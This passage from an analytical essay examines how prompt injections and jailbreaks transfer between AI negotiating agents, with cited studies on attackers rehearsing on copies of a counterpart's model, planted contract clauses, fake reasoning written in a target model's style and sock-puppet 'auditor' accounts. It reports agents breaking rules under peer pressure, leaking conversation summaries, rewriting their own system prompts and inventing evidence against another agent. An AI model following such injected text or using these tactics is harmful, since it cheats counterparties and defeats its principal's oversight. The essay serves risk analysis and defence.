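There are 380 ways to choose one of the 20 models as the source of an attack and another as its target. For each, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They used the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. This is 0.5 if strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 if it separates successes from failures perfectly. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

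No pair of models with highly similar representations had weak transfer. Some pairs with low similarity also had strong transfer, so similar representations seem to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This was only a correlation, and similar models could share weak points for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

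With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, roughly equivalent to going from 44 to 59 shared neighbors out of 100. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher than before, and so did new ones that the researchers optimized on the student. The teacher had not changed, so the student's weaknesses had become a better indicator of the teacher's.

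The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because imitation also changes a student model's style and typical answers. Similarity rose quickly and then leveled off, but transfer did not follow quite the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The experiment also tested open chat models answering single prompts, not agents reading contracts.

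Evidence from closely related models fits the same explanation. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned (trained further) from one base model, Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers trained a simple predictor on the base model's representations of jailbreak prompts. It predicted correctly about 75 percent of the time whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned model that was not used in its training. If a buyer and a seller each fine-tune the same open model, their agents have different weights, but an attacker may still be able to use the public base model to predict which attacks are likely to work on both.

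Attacks that work on resistant models transfer much better than attacks that work on weak ones, and similar representations alone don't explain why. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a text can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. The same pattern would appear if models fell in a strict order of resistance, even if each attack worked in its own way. The transfer matrix doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a text that works on a very resistant model is dangerous to many others.

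### Models from the same family

Two agents can also run different models from the same vendor, such as a flagship for the buyer and a cheaper version for the seller. These models often share training data and methods, so they might share more weak points than models from competing companies.

The GCG strings strongly support this, since they worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models and hardly at all on most models from other vendors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar patterns of vulnerability, as do GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

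In the later contest, which is harder to interpret, attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10 percent of the time. This could be because the two models are from the same family, or because Sonnet was one of the most resistant models in the contest, and attacks that beat resistant models transfer well regardless of family. Being a Claude model was not enough by itself, since attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5 did not pass 10 percent on Opus. Haiku was nearly as resistant as Sonnet, with attacks succeeding 1.3 percent of the time against Haiku and 1.0 percent against Sonnet.

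Other recent tests found little or no family effect for readable text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, optimized jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and tried the resulting prompts on other models. They also measured how often the original prompts worked before any optimization, so it is possible to calculate how much the optimization helped on each target:

| Target | Same family as source? | Original prompts | Optimized prompts | Gain in percentage points |
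|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Gemma-3-9B | No | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 |
| Yi-6B | No | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 |

The average gain was 24 points on the two Qwen models and 23 on the four others, so prompts optimized on one Qwen model worked about as well against a Gemma or Mistral model as against another Qwen model. The optimized prompts worked less often on commercial models, succeeding 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues note that filters around the commercial models could account for some of this difference.

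In one case, injections written for one model worked more often on another company's model than on a larger model from the same family. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes an attacker model trained against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The attacker wrote 100 injections, which the researchers used unchanged on other models. The injections worked 75 percent of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 91 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Asking the target models for more reasoning reduced transfer to some of them but made Flash-Lite more vulnerable. The paper also cautions that a model can resist these injections and still be vulnerable to ones adapted to it.

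An attacker model can also write new text for each target, so its skill transfers rather than a particular attack. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, report that an attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 91 percent of the time against that model and 42 percent against two other model families. An attacker trained against the more resistant gpt-oss-20b succeeded 80 percent of the time against that model and 72 percent against other families. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that an attacker model could succeed against newer commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna, without further training.

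Model family therefore seems to matter most for gibberish strings, whose effect depends on how a model processes particular tokens. For readable text, the target's general resistance matters at least as much as its family. A seller who switches to another vendor's much weaker model could become easier to fool with the attacks that work on the buyer's agent.

### A sale between two different models

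In the contest, a typical attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, and the attacks that had beaten Opus then worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that, in the sale between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly one attempt in 250 to 450 would compromise both agents. The corresponding estimate for two copies of Opus was one in 400.

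An Opus user gets little or no extra protection against joint compromise when the other side runs Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Opus. A text that fools Opus once has only about an even chance of fooling it again, and it may have a better chance of fooling a weaker model. If both sides ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, about one attempt in 24 would compromise both (an 8.5 percent success rate × a repeat rate of about 50 percent). Replacing one of those agents with Opus would make joint compromise much less likely, bringing the risk close to that of two Opus agents, but the remaining Gemini agent would be just as easy to fool on its own.

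These estimates are based on the assumptions that the text applies equally well to both roles and that the contest's sample is typical of all successful attacks. They also describe models from 2025. Better models would lower the rates, but the difference between weak and strong attacks could persist.

When the buyer and seller use different models, most ordinary attacks that beat the weaker model may compromise only one side of the sale. Suppose a text that wasn't selected for its strength has fooled the seller's Gemini agent. If the buyer's agent ran Opus and failed at the contest's average rate for attacks from other models, the text would fool it about 1.7 percent of the time. If the buyer also used Gemini, the text would fool its agent about half the time.

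An attacker with one of the 44 texts that had already beaten Opus would compromise both agents in roughly 22 to 41 percent of sales (about 50 percent × 44 to 81 percent), assuming that, among those 44, how often a text beats one model is unrelated to how often it beats the other. Running different models on the two sides would protect the laptop sale from many weak attacks, but offer little protection from someone who had found a text that works on the stronger model.

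## When the counterpart can rehearse on its own copy

The attacker can also be the buyer or the seller. Suppose the laptop's seller would accept $500 or more and the buyer would pay up to $700. Both use agents that run the same model, and the buyer decides to cheat. Before the sale, the buyer starts another copy of the model, tells it to sell a laptop, and tries one message after another on it. Most of them fail. When one gets the practice seller to accept $400, the buyer sends it to the real seller's agent.

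Because both sides run the same model, the buyer can practice attacks on its own copy, which has the same weaknesses as the seller's agent. Only the seller's agent has to fail, so this is not joint compromise.

*Jailbreaking is Incentivized in LLM-LLM Interactions*, by Sheshadri, Brinkmann and Levoso, reports a simple version of this from a hackathon in October 2023. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 400 examples so that one sentence made it agree to discounts, then had it sell household goods. In their sample negotiations over a $1,000 television, a GPT-4 buyer that didn't know the sentence paid $900, and one that did paid $500. The experiment shows how much a buyer can gain from a known weakness, but not how hard it is to find one, because the researchers planted the weakness and told the buyer about it.

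They also trained a buyer model on negotiations in which the sentence had worked. The model then used the sentence and made up variants without being told to. A company that trains its agent on its own most profitable sales could end up with an agent that attacks, even if nobody intended it.

### What private practice adds

A failed attempt in a live sale may make the seller's agent suspicious or end the conversation, while a failed attempt on the buyer's own copy only uses computing time. At the prompt-injection contest's rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a buyer who sent one untested message per sale would succeed in about one sale in 200. A buyer who rehearsed first would need about 200 attempts to find a message that worked, and would then have a roughly even chance in the real sale if the real seller's situation matched the rehearsed one.

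Further rehearsal can raise those odds by filtering out texts that succeeded by luck, since a text with a 1 percent chance of success will pass all three of three more trials only one time in a million.

If the model has open weights, the buyer can run it on private hardware as often as the hardware allows, without anyone else seeing the attempts. The buyer can also read the probability the model gives each possible next token, and so see whether a change of wording has made a "yes" more likely even when the answer is still no. Access to the weights may add less than the unlimited trials, since Hofer and colleagues found that swapping tokens at random worked about as well as using the weights to choose the swaps.

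A buyer who rehearses through a paid service sees only the model's replies and pays for each one. The provider can log the attempts, close the account, or change the model or its filters before the real sale. But monitoring is harder when the attack resembles haggling, because a buyer practicing on a pretend seller looks much like a firm testing its own sales agent.

Anyone with an account can practice on a model, even if their own agent runs on a different one. But a buyer that uses the same model as the seller already has access. If the buyer doesn't know which model the seller uses, its own is a sensible first guess in a concentrated market.

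### Attacks without rehearsal

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. Some businesses had manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and a mild and a strong prompt injection.

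Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary. The fake awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

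The researchers wrote these texts in advance and did not adapt them to each model. Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the five fixed tactics, but that does not show it would resist a seller who had practiced on it.

Customers' agents in the same market also had a weakness that sellers could exploit without any attack text. They tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 93 percent of the time. A seller with a copy of the buyer's model could discover this habit in a few trials, then answer quickly with a high price.

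*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up by Huang, Payne and colleagues, tested two copies of one model against each other. A seller had ten coffee beans and valued them at $4 each, while a buyer had $30 and valued them at $8 each. They had five turns to agree. The researchers counted a loss whenever an agent accepted a deal that was worse for it than walking away. In 1,000 negotiations between two GPT-5 agents with no special strategies, neither side made a loss.

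The researchers then generated about 12 strategies from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to the buyer. Many were absurd, such as citing made-up treaties or claiming that a payment system couldn't go above a certain price. Against a GPT-5 buyer with these strategies, a GPT-5 seller made a loss in 0.5 percent of negotiations, a Gemini 2.5 Flash seller in 0.2 percent and a Qwen3-4B seller in 17.1 percent.

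Only the GPT-5 seller faced a copy of itself. Its loss rate was slightly higher than Gemini's, but both are so low that the difference could be chance. The 0.5 percent is an average over strategies that nobody had tested beforehand. A buyer who practiced would keep the ones that worked, and how much that helped would depend on whether the same strategies kept winning. The loss rate also leaves out bad deals that weren't losses, such as a seller agreeing to $4.01 a bean when it could have gotten $6.

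Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, studied who is harmed when an attack on a shopping agent succeeds. They planted instructions in the reviews and product information of a simulated online shop. They tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two browser programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse. The study had 264 attack cases, including some that tampered with the user's own request, and 3,168 runs.

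Planted instructions that harmed sellers, for example through malicious cancellations or distorted reviews, succeeded in 57 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the browser program. Those that harmed users, for example through unwanted purchases or leaked data, succeeded in about 50 percent, and those that harmed the platform succeeded in 46 to 48 percent on average. Attacks on users disrupted the shopping task in only about 19 percent of runs, so a victim would often see the task completed and suspect nothing.

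The shop had no seller's agent, so these results only suggest what a counterpart could do. Instructions to buy a different product worked in 71 to 79 percent of runs when the product was in the category the user wanted, but in only 28 to 31 percent when it wasn't. This is worrying because a laptop seller always knows that the buyer wants a laptop, and can write the attack to fit.

### Opponents that learn

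*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the laptop buyer's rehearsal. GPT-5.2 played four simple economic games against a target agent whose instructions stayed fixed. An automated search wrote variants of GPT-5.2's own instructions, tried them on the target, kept the four most profitable and varied those again, for five rounds. At these settings, it tried at most about 60 variants. Its only feedback was GPT-5.2's profit. The researchers reached every target through OpenRouter, a paid service that offers many companies' models, so the search didn't use any model's weights.

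They repeated this for six target models, one of which was GPT-5.2 itself. These are the opponent's average profits in that same-model case:

| Game | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a sum of money | 20.25 | 39.10 |
| Buyer and seller agreeing on a price | 17.85 | 36.75 |
| Sealed-bid auction | 7.62 | 16.80 |
| Funding a joint project | 16.50 | 31.30 |

In the first game, the two sides split 100 points and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. Before the search, the opponent took about half of the 40 points. Afterwards, it averaged 39.10 points and the target averaged −13.10, although the target could have got zero by refusing the deal.

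Every deal produces 40 points in total, but those two averages add up to only 26. So about 13 of the 20 test negotiations must have ended in a deal, and the other seven without one. In each deal, the opponent must have averaged roughly 60 points and the target roughly −20.

In this game, the search raised the opponent's profit by about 19 points against GPT-5.2 and by 21 to 45 points against the other five models, so GPT-5.2 was not especially easy for its own copy to exploit. The opponent benefited from practicing on its target, which it could do with all six models.

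Wang, Politi and colleagues describe most of the learned tactics as negotiating tricks, such as false urgency, invented rules and claims of a fixed limit. Several of their examples also contain fake instructions from an official or evaluator, which are prompt injections by the usual definition. A prompt-injection filter might catch these instructions, but it would find little to flag in a false deadline.

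Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained the attacking model instead of searching for better instructions. The attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had no tools and had to persuade an agent running Qwen2.5-32B to misuse its own, for example to reveal private data. On 41 difficult tasks not used in training, the attacker's success rate rose from 1.7 percent to 67.0 percent. On tasks it solved at least once, the average number of attempts needed for a first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Training took 156 GPU-hours on A100s.

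The two models were related but not identical, so this is only indirect evidence about a same-model sale. But the method needs only the target's replies and summaries of its tools' output, so a buyer could use it on a copy of its own model. The researchers also point out that an attacker can train on local hardware, where no provider can monitor it, before trying a commercial model. The attack may not work there, since their attacker's success rate on models from other developers ranged from zero to 57.8 percent.

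People can rehearse too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. Participants could test their instructions in a practice environment, and had five days to do so for the final. The agents then met in about 120,000 negotiations, some in scenarios the participants had not practiced. The researchers include prompt injection among the effective strategies. Participants practiced without knowing their rivals' instructions, which is closer to the laptop buyer's position than a search against a fixed target. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model.

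| Experiment | Same model on both sides? | Did the attacker practice on the target's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | No, in the television example | No, the buyer was told of the weakness |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not a test of this, because researchers wrote the attacks | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, when GPT-5 was the seller | No |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | No agent on the other side | No |
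| Wang, Politi and colleagues | Yes, when GPT-5.2 was the target | Yes |
| Nellessen and Kachman | No, but the same family | Yes |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

### What the buyer still doesn't know

A copy of the model is not a copy of the seller's agent. The buyer doesn't know the seller's system prompt, the lowest price the seller would accept (its reservation price) or what the agent has permission to do. Write p(x, c) for the chance that text x works on an agent with context c. The buyer can make up several plausible contexts, c₁ to cₙ, and choose the text with the highest average success across them:

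(p(x, c₁) + … + p(x, cₙ)) / n

In the real sale, the chance of success is p(x, c\*), where c\* is the seller's actual context. The average over the invented contexts estimates this chance well only if those contexts resemble the real one.

The system prompt can matter a great deal. Wang, Politi and colleagues had each target model read the transcripts of its worst results and write a few rules for itself, which they added to its instructions. When GPT-5.2 then faced the same trained opponent again, its average result in the splitting game rose from −13.10 to 9.30. This resembles a sale in which the seller's prompt contains rules that the buyer's practice copy lacked. Before the rules were added, the opponent had an easier task than a real buyer would, because it had practiced against the same instructions and costs that it faced in the test.

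Not knowing the reservation price may be less of a handicap. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents given information about the other side's preferences did not reliably get better deals. An attack that gets the seller's agent to sell below its minimum can also work without the buyer learning that minimum.

The selling software's permissions are just as hard to guess. If the real software blocks any sale below $500 unless the seller approves it, and the buyer's pretend seller has no such limit, a text that looks perfect in rehearsal could fail every time with the real one.

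The software around the model also affects how often an attack succeeds. In the shopping-agent study, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 in 42 percent of runs in NanoBrowser and 53 percent in BrowserUse. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded in 69 percent of runs in NanoBrowser and 54 percent in BrowserUse. A buyer who practices with different software may therefore pick a text that works poorly against the real agent.

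### Does the advantage cancel out?

If both sides have the same model, both can rehearse, but at least one can still gain by doing so, as the laptop sale shows.

At an honest price of $600, the buyer pays $100 less than the laptop is worth to them and the seller gets $100 more than their minimum. Suppose an attack works as often as it did in the splitting game between two copies of GPT-5.2. In 65 percent of sales, an attacking buyer gets the laptop for $400, gaining $300 while the seller loses $100. The other 35 percent of sales fall through. If practice costs $5 per sale, the attacker averages $190 (0.65 × 300 − 5) and the honest side averages −$65. An attacking seller can do the same by getting the buyer to pay $800.

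Wang, Politi and colleagues did not test two attackers against each other. Suppose that 65 percent of those sales still go through, and that each side wins half of them. Each side then averages $60:

| | Seller is honest | Seller attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | Buyer $100, seller $100 | Buyer −$65, seller $190 |
| **Buyer attacks** | Buyer $190, seller −$65 | Buyer $60, seller $60 |

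The buyer earns more by attacking whether the seller is honest ($190 instead of $100) or also attacks ($60 instead of −$65), and the same is true for the seller. Yet both are worse off if both attack than if both are honest, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument does not depend on the exact figure of $60. Any deal divides the same $200, so two equally skilled attackers who complete a share d of their sales and each spend c dollars on practice average 100d − c dollars each. This is less than $100 unless every sale goes through and practice is free. The advantage cancels in that neither side comes out ahead of the other, but both pay for practice and lose sales.

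Rehearsal makes attacking worthwhile in this example. If a failed attack always ends the sale, attacking an honest seller beats honest bargaining only when the attack works more than 35 percent of the time (300 × 0.35 − 5 = 100). An untested message with a 0.5 percent chance of working would earn $1.50 on average, compared with $100 from honest bargaining. A rehearsed message with a 50 percent chance would earn an average of $145 after the $5 cost of practice.

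An honest party that expects an attack can also refuse to trade, since making nothing is better than losing $65. Honest buyers and sellers may then give up sales that would have benefited both.

The seller can also rehearse for defense by attacking its own copy, finding out what works and writing rules against it, as in the GPT-5.2 test. Those rules raised the target's average to 9.30 points, equivalent to about $47 in the laptop sale. But that still left up to 30.70 of the 40 points for the opponent, so attacking may have remained more profitable than honest bargaining. The opponent can also search for attacks again after the rules are written. In preliminary tests, Wang, Politi and colleagues found that most of the improved targets resisted a new search, while a minority needed more rounds of training.

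A retailer also has much more incentive to rehearse than a private buyer does. A retailer that sells 10,000 laptops could spend $10,000 on practice, or $1 per sale. A private buyer using the same AI model would have to recover the whole cost of practice from a single laptop.

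## Why the other side's agent is not a second check

When two people trade a used laptop, each gives the other some protection against strangers. Suppose a fraudster posing as the seller emails the buyer and asks for the $600 to go to a new account. The buyer may well mention this to the seller, who replies that the account hasn't changed. The seller provides this check without being hired to, because the seller is a different person who knows different things and wants the money to arrive.

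It is tempting to expect the same from two agents. To protect a principal, though, a counterpart has to meet four conditions:

1. It fails on different attacks from the principal's own agent.
2. It sees the information that shows something is wrong.
3. It has a reason to object.
4. It can stop the deal before any harm occurs.

The human seller in the example meets all four, and missing any one of them can be enough to defeat the check.

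### How two copies measure up

Two copies of the same model tend to fail on the same attacks. In the prompt-injection contest, an attack that had worked once on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on a fresh copy about half the time. A second copy would catch some of the attacks that beat the first, but a far smaller share than the 99.5 percent of attacks that Opus resisted overall.

Even a cautious agent can only catch warning signs that reach its context. Both agents read the contract, but the seller's agent doesn't see a fake email to the buyer's agent unless somebody forwards it. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents in which the coordinating agent recognized that a request was harmful, but another agent carried it out anyway because it had received only its own small step.

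An agent acts for its own principal, so it has a clear reason to object only to terms that hurt that principal. It might also object to terms that hurt the other side if it knew the other agent was a copy of itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With a similarity score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, then fell back to zero at higher scores.

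This is an unreliable basis for protection. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected the other player to cooperate too. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to random scores, so an attacker could make up a score. Cooperating in a game with known payoffs is also very different from noticing a harmful clause in somebody else's contract.

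Either agent can stop a deal by refusing to sign, but a payment may be final within seconds, so an objection that arrives after the buyer's agent has paid is too late. An agent may also ignore the other's warning. In a second example from Arora and colleagues, one agent refused a harmful task, so the coordinator gave it to another agent, which completed it. A buyer's agent that is already following a hidden instruction could similarly disregard the seller's agent.

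### Three planted clauses

How much each condition matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose again that both agents read the poisoned bill-of-sale template, whose hidden text now states that a certain clause is standard and must stay in.

In one version, the clause charges the buyer and the seller $25 each for registering the sale with the website. Both principals lose money, both agents can read the clause, and either can refuse to sign, so the check fails only because the agents share a weakness. With the hypothetical collection of 50 strong texts and 950 useless ones, the buyer's agent alone would accept the fee in 4.5 percent of sales, and two copies would both accept it in 4.05 percent. The seller's agent therefore removes only a tenth of the risk.

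In another version, a clause waives the buyer's right to return the laptop if it is faulty. The clause benefits the seller, so even an honest seller's agent that understands it perfectly will accept it. Giving the seller a different model, even one that no attack can fool, changes nothing. If the buyer's agent misses the clause 4.5 percent of the time, the buyer is stuck with it that often. A seller who wants repeat customers might tell the agent to point out such clauses, but the buyer can't count on that.

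Shared weights explain only part of the problem. When a term moves value from one side to the other, the side that gains has no reason to object, even if the two models have nothing in common.

The last version names a stranger's account as the clearing account for the $600. Here the seller's agent comes closest to being a real check, because the seller stands to lose the payment and may have given the agent the real account number. But the agent's role is to protect the seller. If the clause fools only the buyer's agent, the seller keeps the laptop and the buyer loses $600. The seller's knowledge helps the buyer only if the buyer's agent asks for confirmation before it pays and the clause hasn't already fooled the seller's agent.

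For a seller's agent that runs a copy of the buyer's model, the cases compare as follows:

| | $25 fee for each side | No right of return | Payment to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on different attacks? | Often not | Makes no difference | Often not |
| Sees the relevant information? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the real account number |
| Has a reason to object? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can stop the deal? | Yes, by not signing | Yes, but it won't | Only before the buyer pays |
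| Could a different model help? | Yes | No | Yes, if the buyer's agent asks first |

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

A counterpart can also increase the risk if its messages make the buyer's agent less cautious. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. Seventeen models complied when the instruction came in a user's message, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on, including Llama 4, which had resisted the other two methods.

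This doesn't show that agents trust the other side's agent. The agent that received the instruction was meant to carry out whatever the other agent sent, so it was more like a firm's own payments agent than the other party to a sale. Lupinacci and colleagues also counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 runs, so their count doesn't show whether some models complied more often than others. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

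Other comparisons give a different order. In the financial-analysis team that Paul and Nandy attacked, instructions from other agents worked less often than those in outside material, but more often than direct attempts to override the system's instructions, which succeeded 19 percent of the time. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), most models sent more money to humans than to other agents in a trust game. Models don't seem to have a general tendency to trust other agents. What they are told about the relationship probably matters more. In *Mind Viruses*, agents were easier to infect when the setup presented the others as teammates.

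Another agent's actions may sway a model more than its arguments do. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could read messages from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. Without pressure, it opened the folder in 33 percent of runs. When teammates argued that it should, the rate fell to between 9 and 17 percent, depending on the argument.

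However, the agent broke the rule more often when teammates first agreed to respect it and later said they had changed their minds. One reversal raised the violation rate from 33 to 48 percent. In the main experiment, which had a higher starting rate, violations rose from 44 percent with no reversals to 74 percent with four and 98 percent with eight. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason.

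Check Point sells security software for agents, and the test used one model in one scenario, which the researchers had tuned to leave the agent undecided. But they changed only one thing at a time, so the influence looks real. If a seller's agent first questioned the clearing account and then accepted it because of the hidden text, the change would look to the buyer's agent like one of these reversals. The buyer's log might contain no trace of the reversal's effect.

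### Do copies trust their own model's writing?

An agent running the same model would be an especially poor check if models favored their own writing. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, and the models preferred the model-written ones. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favored its own writing most.

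Every model tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. The extra preference for a model's own text averaged only 1.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with no extra preference. The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. These were older models, but the result suggests that a seller's agent writes persuasively for a buyer's agent because both are language models, whether or not they are the same model.

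An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests the opposite. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Their bias toward the model-written passage was 14.8 points stronger when the answering model had written it. Żatuchin notes that a model's own passage restates the answer it would have given anyway, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for its own text from agreement with what the text says. That distinction matters little in a sale between copies of the same model, because the buyer's copy also learned whatever the seller's copy asserts from its training.

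Models are also bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text did about as well as guessing. But models tend to prefer the name of whichever model they think they are, according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). An attacker can exploit this preference by falsely claiming to run the same model.

A stronger bias appears when a model judges something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. The models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code usually moved its average rating by less than half a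 point out of ten. A message from the seller's agent doesn't appear as the buyer's agent's own turn, so it shouldn't trigger this bias even if a copy of the same model wrote it. The bias is much more likely to affect a buyer who asks an agent, in the same conversation, whether the deal it just made was sound.

A model can mistake someone else's text for its own when the style matches. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge where a text comes from largely by how it sounds, even when a label marks it as outside material. They added fake reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4 percent of the requests then complied with about 60 percent on average. Absurd reasoning worked nearly as well as plausible reasoning, but rewording the fake reasoning to remove the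 style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

If a seller's agent leaked its private reasoning into a message, a copy of the same model on the buyer's side would read text in exactly the style it treats as its own. Nobody seems to have tested this between a buyer and a seller. The trick doesn't require shared weights, since another language model wrote the fake reasoning after seeing a few examples.

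### What agreement is worth

How much protection the second agent's approval adds depends on the conditional probability that it approves a bad contract given that the first agent has approved it.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 laptop contracts contain the $25 fee, that each agent misses half of these, and that neither agent ever rejects a sound contract. The buyer's agent approves 990 contracts, of which ten, or one in 99, are bad. If a second agent with independent failures checks those 990, it approves 985, of which five, or one in 197, are bad. This roughly halves the risk. If the second agent is a copy that repeats nine of the first one's ten misses, it approves 989 contracts, of which nine, or one in 110, are bad, so the risk hardly falls.

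The seller's agent would approve the contract with or without the clause that takes away the buyer's right of return, so its approval can't help the buyer tell whether the clause is there. But a single objection from either copy proves that something is wrong, because agents in this example never reject sound contracts.

Microsoft Research tested what happens when agents rely on agreement, using the same live platform where its self-spreading message had circulated. The tester registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each wrote to a victim's agent about the same invented audit. The messages differed in wording and timing so that they seemed unrelated. Each named the other two accounts as fellow auditors who could confirm the story, so any agent that tried to verify it with them was asking the same tester.

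Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another ran a function that wrote the attacker's text into its own system prompt. Some agents refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential." Microsoft Research gives no success rate, so the test shows that false corroboration can work but not how often.

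One person controlled all three accounts, so they would have confirmed the audit whether or not it was real. A buyer whose agent runs the same model as the seller's has a milder version of this problem, because the two agents are likely to agree even when the contract is bad.

Agents that don't belong to the attacker can also produce false confirmation. In another test on the platform, the tester manipulated one agent into accusing another of suspicious behavior and nudged a few more to support the accusation. In the resulting thread, 42 agents posted 299 comments, and some of the agents made up further evidence. To an outsider, they would have looked like dozens of independent witnesses. One agent that called the thread a "witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes.

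### Four objections

A buyer and a seller want opposite things, which might make each agent read the other's proposals critically. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that arranged travel, property or insurance for a user by talking to an outside agent with hostile aims. For example, the outside agent tried to get the assistant to cancel appointments or buy extras the user didn't want. Across all three areas, such attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 60 percent against GPT-5. Attempts to sell GPT-5's users something against their wishes succeeded 48 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the area. Both models faced the same conflict of interest, so the conflict alone can't explain Sonnet's better result.

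The two sides' interests also conflict on only part of a deal. The agents haggle over the price because one side's gain is the other's loss. But both sides want the payment to arrive, so their agents wouldn't normally argue about an account number, and a false one may get less scrutiny than a $20 discount.

The best reason to expect the other side's agent to catch an attack is that the two sides hold different facts. A seller's agent that knows the real account number should be harder to fool than a copy that doesn't. But the attacker can avoid contradicting that number by describing the clearing account as a safe place that later forwards the money to the seller. With the $25 fee, perhaps neither side has any fact that exposes the fraud.

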